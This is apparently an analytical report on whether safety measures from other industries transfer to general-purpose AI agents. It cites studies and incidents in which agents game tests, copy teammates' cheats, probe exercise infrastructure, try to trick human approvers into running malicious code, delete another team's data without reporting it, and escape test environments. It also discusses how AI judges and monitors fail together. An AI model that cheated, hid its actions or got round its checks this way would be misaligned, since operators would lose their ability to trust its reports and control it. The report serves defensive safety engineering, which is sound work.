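The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. No official account therefore establishes what part, if any, AI played.

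Newsweek also reports that Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to press reports citing US officials, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame for the Minab strike. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time.

The companies have not accepted responsibility. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

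These accounts could all be accurate. If an old database listed the school as a military building, software could have processed the entry correctly and a person could have approved the strike. Palantir's statement does not establish that the software worked well, and Amodei's does not establish how carefully anyone checked the target. Forces struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Spending half an hour verifying each target that day would have required about 21 teams working around the clock. Staff may have checked many of the targets months earlier, which would have reduced the work that day but made outdated information more likely.

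The directive probably would not have required a senior review of Maven's targeting role anyway, because Maven recommends targets and people select them, so it does not meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. A program can still influence who dies by controlling what those people see, in what order and how quickly they have to respond. To work out Maven's influence at Minab, investigators would need to know what the software showed, how old its information was, which warnings reached the person who approved the strike and how long that person spent on the decision. Armed forces could record this information for every strike and have someone outside the chain of command examine a sample.

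### The four domains compared

The table gives the main US rules for each domain, with the European ones where they differ in kind.

| | Power and water | Road vehicles | Medicine | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may decide | Mostly forecasts and advice; some direct control | All driving within set conditions | Usually advice; a few diagnoses and doses | Some weapons select targets; other software recommends them |
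| Hardest constraint | Continuous service | Deadlines of a second or less | Late feedback in screening; constant dosing in pumps | Little time, an active enemy and irreversible results |
| What the rules require | Voluntary guidance; binding EU duties from December 2027 | Self-certification, state permits and crash reports | Approval before sale, which can include planned changes | Senior and legal review, with exemptions and waivers |
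| What the record shows | Little public evidence | Far fewer injury crashes for Waymo; deaths unresolved; other fleets unknown | Good trial results for some devices; early recalls for others | Fatal errors under human supervision; AI's role at Minab not established |
| Who produced the evidence | Mostly vendors | Waymo and insurers, both using Waymo's mileage | Manufacturers, regulators and independent researchers | Armed forces and the press |

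## Whether safety measures carry over from one domain to another

Process plants fit trips that work whatever the controller commands, and medical regulators approve planned changes in advance. Anyone responsible for a general-purpose agent would like to borrow such measures. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The measure works in domain A.
2. It works there because certain conditions hold.
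3. Those conditions also hold in domain B.

The conclusion that the measure will work in domain B follows only if the listed conditions are enough to make it work, and engineers rarely have a complete list. They easily overlook a condition that has always held, such as that a valve stays the same valve from one day to the next. If a condition fails in domain B, the measure may still work there for some other reason, but its record in domain A is no longer good evidence that it will.

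Five conditions support most of the measures that people propose to borrow, and agents built on general-purpose models often break them.

### The system stays the same after approval

A regulator who approves an insulin pump can expect later pumps to behave like the ones in the trial, but an operator who rents a model over the internet may not get the model it asked for. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested AI judges, models that decide whether to block an agent's proposed action. Yang sent 112 batches of actions to Claude Opus 5, but an older model, Opus 4.8, completed 50 of them. In 36 of those 50 batches, the only sign of the switch was the field in the reply that names the model.

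Such a switch can matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 actions it should have blocked, while the newer Sonnet 5 missed 95. Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5, so an operator annoyed by false alarms might have welcomed the update. Yang ran the two models under slightly different conditions, which may explain part of the gap. The model listed as Opus 4.8 in the operator's records missed 48 dangerous actions in one round of tests and 72 in another.

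Operators can restore much of this condition by keeping the model version fixed, logging which model answers, and running a standard test every night. If the test includes 100 dangerous actions, a change like the one between the two Sonnets would raise the expected number of misses from about 4 to 17. Increases in rare errors are harder to detect. If an error rate rises tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a test of 100 cases still has a 37% chance of showing no errors.

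### Safeguards fail independently

A single weakness can defeat several AI safeguards at once, just as one command bypassed several of PocketOS's protections. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven AI safety techniques against seven general ways they could fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share weaknesses. Researchers should therefore often prefer a less reliable technique that fails for different reasons.

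Yang measured the overlap for checks on agents' actions, using the same 560 actions.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The fixed rules are 174 text patterns that a program searches for in the proposed action. They were slightly less accurate than the second judge but much more useful when combined with the first.

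Reliability engineers describe such overlap with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its partner. If each of two checks fails with probability p, then:

chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

A β of about 0.47 fits the two judges' results and gives a joint miss rate of 0.049 + 0.003 = 0.052. The first term is a floor, because further judges with the same weakness cannot reduce it. When Yang added a third judge from the same company, the joint miss rate fell only from 5.2% to 4.6%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a beta factor to agents that vote on an answer and identifies another floor, which is the chance that the rule combining the votes fails. Adding agents cannot reduce that chance.

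Using judges from different companies did not make them independent either. Some actions may be hard for any language model to judge, but Yang could not establish how much of the overlap this explains, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62%. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes treating checkers from one model family as highly or even fully correlated unless there is better evidence. This is a sensible default because assuming independence would mean claiming a thousandfold improvement that nobody has measured.

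*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains that shared weaknesses can also reduce risk when one failed step is enough to fail the whole task. If each of ten steps fails 1% of the time, nearly 10% of tasks fail when the step failures are independent, but only 1% fail when they always coincide. An operator might therefore benefit from using one model for all the steps and something quite different to check them.

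#### Cheating that spreads between agents

These calculations assume that one agent's failure does not change how the others behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this assumption in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to produce the answer that test expected. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or stop and report the faulty test.

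Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. He then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose an operator has four such agents solve a problem in turn and trusts an answer that all four support. If the agents cheated independently, all four would cheat on about one in 42,000 problems (0.07⁴). But if an automatic check accepts the first agent's cheat and each later agent copies it 94% of the time, all four cheat on about 6% of problems (0.07 × 0.94³).

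Catching a cheat did not always stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. In a gas plant, by contrast, finding one stuck valve does not make the others more likely to stick. Warnings from honest agents helped, but their timing mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% if it had. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record would make sense, though Vaid did not test this.

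One sentence in an agent's instructions could also change its behaviour. When agents were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Keeping the same model version therefore does not keep the system the same if staff can edit its instructions.

Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Evidence is mixed on whether cheating carries over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. But in networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from neighbour to neighbour, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

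### The range of situations is bounded

Engineers can test a van's braking monitor across the whole range of speeds and distances, but nobody can foresee every email an agent might receive. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems, which face situations that are easier to list.

Fixed rules become much less reliable when the domain changes. Yang's rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions of the kinds they were developed on, but 53% in a set that covered cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains. No attacker was trying to evade the rules. In that set, combining the rules with a judge would still let through about half of the dangerous actions that the judge missed alone.

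An operator can often limit an agent's actions even if it can't limit the situations it faces. Suppose a hospital pharmacy's agent reads requests from any ward, in any wording, but the ordering system accepts only 400 listed drugs and no more than a week's normal supply of each. The pharmacy can work out the largest possible order in advance without having to predict the requests. Dai and colleagues call limits such as capacity structural constraints, and distinguish them from constraints on the meaning or quality of an output. The pharmacy's limits don't ensure quality, because the agent can still order the wrong drug from the list.

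### The system does not work against its safeguards

Reliability engineering mostly treats failures, such as a worn sensor missing a reading, as random, but an agent pursuing a goal may search for gaps in its safeguards. Suppose a filter blocks all but one of 1,000 forbidden requests. An agent that makes one of these requests by mistake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, while an agent that tries them all at ten per second will get through in under two minutes.

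This can happen without a hostile aim, simply because a model is pursuing a good score. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that five models had cheated on hacking exercises, for instance by searching for published answers or attacking systems outside the exercise. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says the models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Most of them would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

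Written rules reduce such behaviour but do not end it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models increasingly strict instructions not to cheat on security exercises. The strictest version listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell overall from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it rose in four models, and some of it shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure.

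An agent can influence a human approver too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that agents in another British test tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

Measures carry over without this condition if they work no matter how dishonest the agent is or how much it knows about them. Examples are a bank's payment limit and a backup in an account that the agent cannot reach. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, a post on a security vendor's blog, Dang reports telling five models to cheat and finding that one fixed policy on tool calls stopped roughly 79% of the cheats that would otherwise have succeeded. That is useful, but the rest got through. Agents capable enough to find unknown flaws may also defeat better barriers, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face.

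Logs that the agent cannot alter also carry over from one domain to another. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. None of the agents in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in such a collection.

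Methods of safety analysis only partly carry over to autonomous AI. A fault tree still shows which failures would combine to cause harm, but its probabilities are of little use if an agent can deliberately cause several of those failures. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) carries over better because it identifies what could go wrong without estimating how often.

### Past accidents tell us about future ones

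The aviation industry has learned a great deal from crashes because aircraft of one type fly for decades, so once investigators find a cause, airlines can correct it across the fleet. But an AI model may be out of use before anyone has finished investigating what it did.

In December 2026 the safety-testing company Gray Swan published results on how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

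| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. A company that had recorded Gemini 3.8 Flash's mistakes for a year would learn little about how often Gemini 4 Neon cheats, although Google made both. Evidence about one model still helps somewhat in predicting how others from the same company will behave, since the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the ranking of companies depends on the test. In the British study, which used older models, OpenAI's cheated more often than Anthropic's. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best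 at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but in none of the 84 runs in which Vaid showed it a cheat that had been accepted. These results do not conflict, because 84 runs without cheating rule out only rates above about 3.5%, and Gray Swan's margin of error extends from 1.2% to 7.8%.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the claim that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about higher-stakes work. This claim has some support. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a 4% cheating rate on coding chores is not an estimate of how often the same model would conceal a fault in a power station.

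There are many reports of real incidents, but the data is poor. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and rates 121 of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Users posted the reports, an AI system labelled them, and nobody has verified them. The number of tasks that went well is also unknown, so the collection cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, as crash reports and mileage can for Waymo.

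Investigating a single case can be difficult too. After the Hugging Face breach, METR (2026) had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, and some of the agents' activity was missing from the data. METR left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (Huang, 2026) compares two incidents that drew similar headlines, in which agents escaped from tests. Huang attributes one to the company's operations and the other to the model's alignment, with remedies that barely overlap.

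Information about the setting does carry over from these incidents. After reading about PocketOS, a company can remove its own agent's permission to delete live data, even if it doesn't know how often the model would use that permission. An incident report is therefore most useful to others if it records what the agent could access, which safeguard finally stopped it, and the model's version.

### What operators can take from developers

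Operators of plants and vehicles could in turn adopt the developers' practice of testing for dangerous abilities before release. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides a risk into the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the ability that makes it possible.

Suppose a water company has a maintenance agent on its office network. An outsider could send it a false work order, and if the agent can find flaws in software, it might open a route to the pumps. The company cannot remove the outsider or the agent's ability to find flaws, but it can change the environment the agent works in. Hacking matters more to a waterworks than self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and most of the other abilities tested in the updated edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

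There is a strong case that sector rules are enough for narrow AI systems. The AI controllers at the Fadhili gas plant cannot write malicious software, so testing them for that ability would waste money. Even for a general-purpose agent, a regulator could argue that its access to equipment matters more than its abilities. Existing guidance advises plants to keep outside systems away from control equipment. Few water companies could run a good test of an agent's hacking ability, and developers have already run such tests.

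The opposing case is that sector tests check whether a system does its job and may not cover its other abilities. An agent could pass every test of its maintenance summaries and still be able to break through the barrier between the office network and the pumps. A model update could add that ability even if nobody at the plant changed anything. The regulator's argument depends on the barrier holding against the agent itself.

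Sector rules are probably enough for narrow systems, but general-purpose agents need a modest addition to them. The water company could get the results of the developer's ability tests and run one test of its own. A tester playing an attacker would control the agent in a copy of the company's network, with the agent's real credentials, and try to reach the pumps. The company could also decide in advance that if the developer reports a large rise in hacking ability, the agent will lose its access until it passes the test again.

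The company should also ask how a model got its test scores. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that cheating may become a larger threat to the integrity of such tests. In Kouremetis's study, models given no special instructions passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The higher figure overstates how well the models do the set task, but a model that passes by breaking into the grading system has shown an ability that the score does not measure.

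### Which measures transfer

The table sorts the main measures by how well they transfer to general-purpose agents.

| Measure | How well it transfers | Why, or what has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and spending caps enforced outside the agent | As they stand | They do not rely on the agent's honesty |
| Delays before deletion, and backups out of the agent's reach | As they stand | They work the same way for any model, though someone must check during the delay |
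| Physical trips with their own sensors | As they stand, for physical equipment | They ignore the agent's commands |
| Layered checks | With changes | Use different kinds of check and measure how often they miss the same action |
| Runtime assurance | With changes | Confine it to actions that a simple program can judge |
| Staged introduction and safety cases | With changes | Repeat the affected tests when the model, instructions or tools change |
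| Hazard analysis | With changes | Include an agent that looks for ways around its safeguards |
| Incident reporting | With changes | Record versions, permissions and the total number of tasks |
| Testing for dangerous abilities, borrowed from developers | With changes | Test what the agent can reach in the operator's own network |
| Multiplying the failure rates of similar AI checkers | Poorly | They often miss the same things |
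| Proving rare failures impossible by counting clean trials | Poorly | The agent may change, or recognise the trial |
| Predicting one model's failure rate from another's record | Poorly | Rates differ too much, even within one company |

Most of the safety measures that transfer unchanged restrict or delay an agent's actions. A hospital network that uses an agent to find beds could limit how many beds the agent reserves at once, but it could not accept a delay. It would have to rely more on introducing the agent in stages and on layered checks, and repeat the tests after every update.
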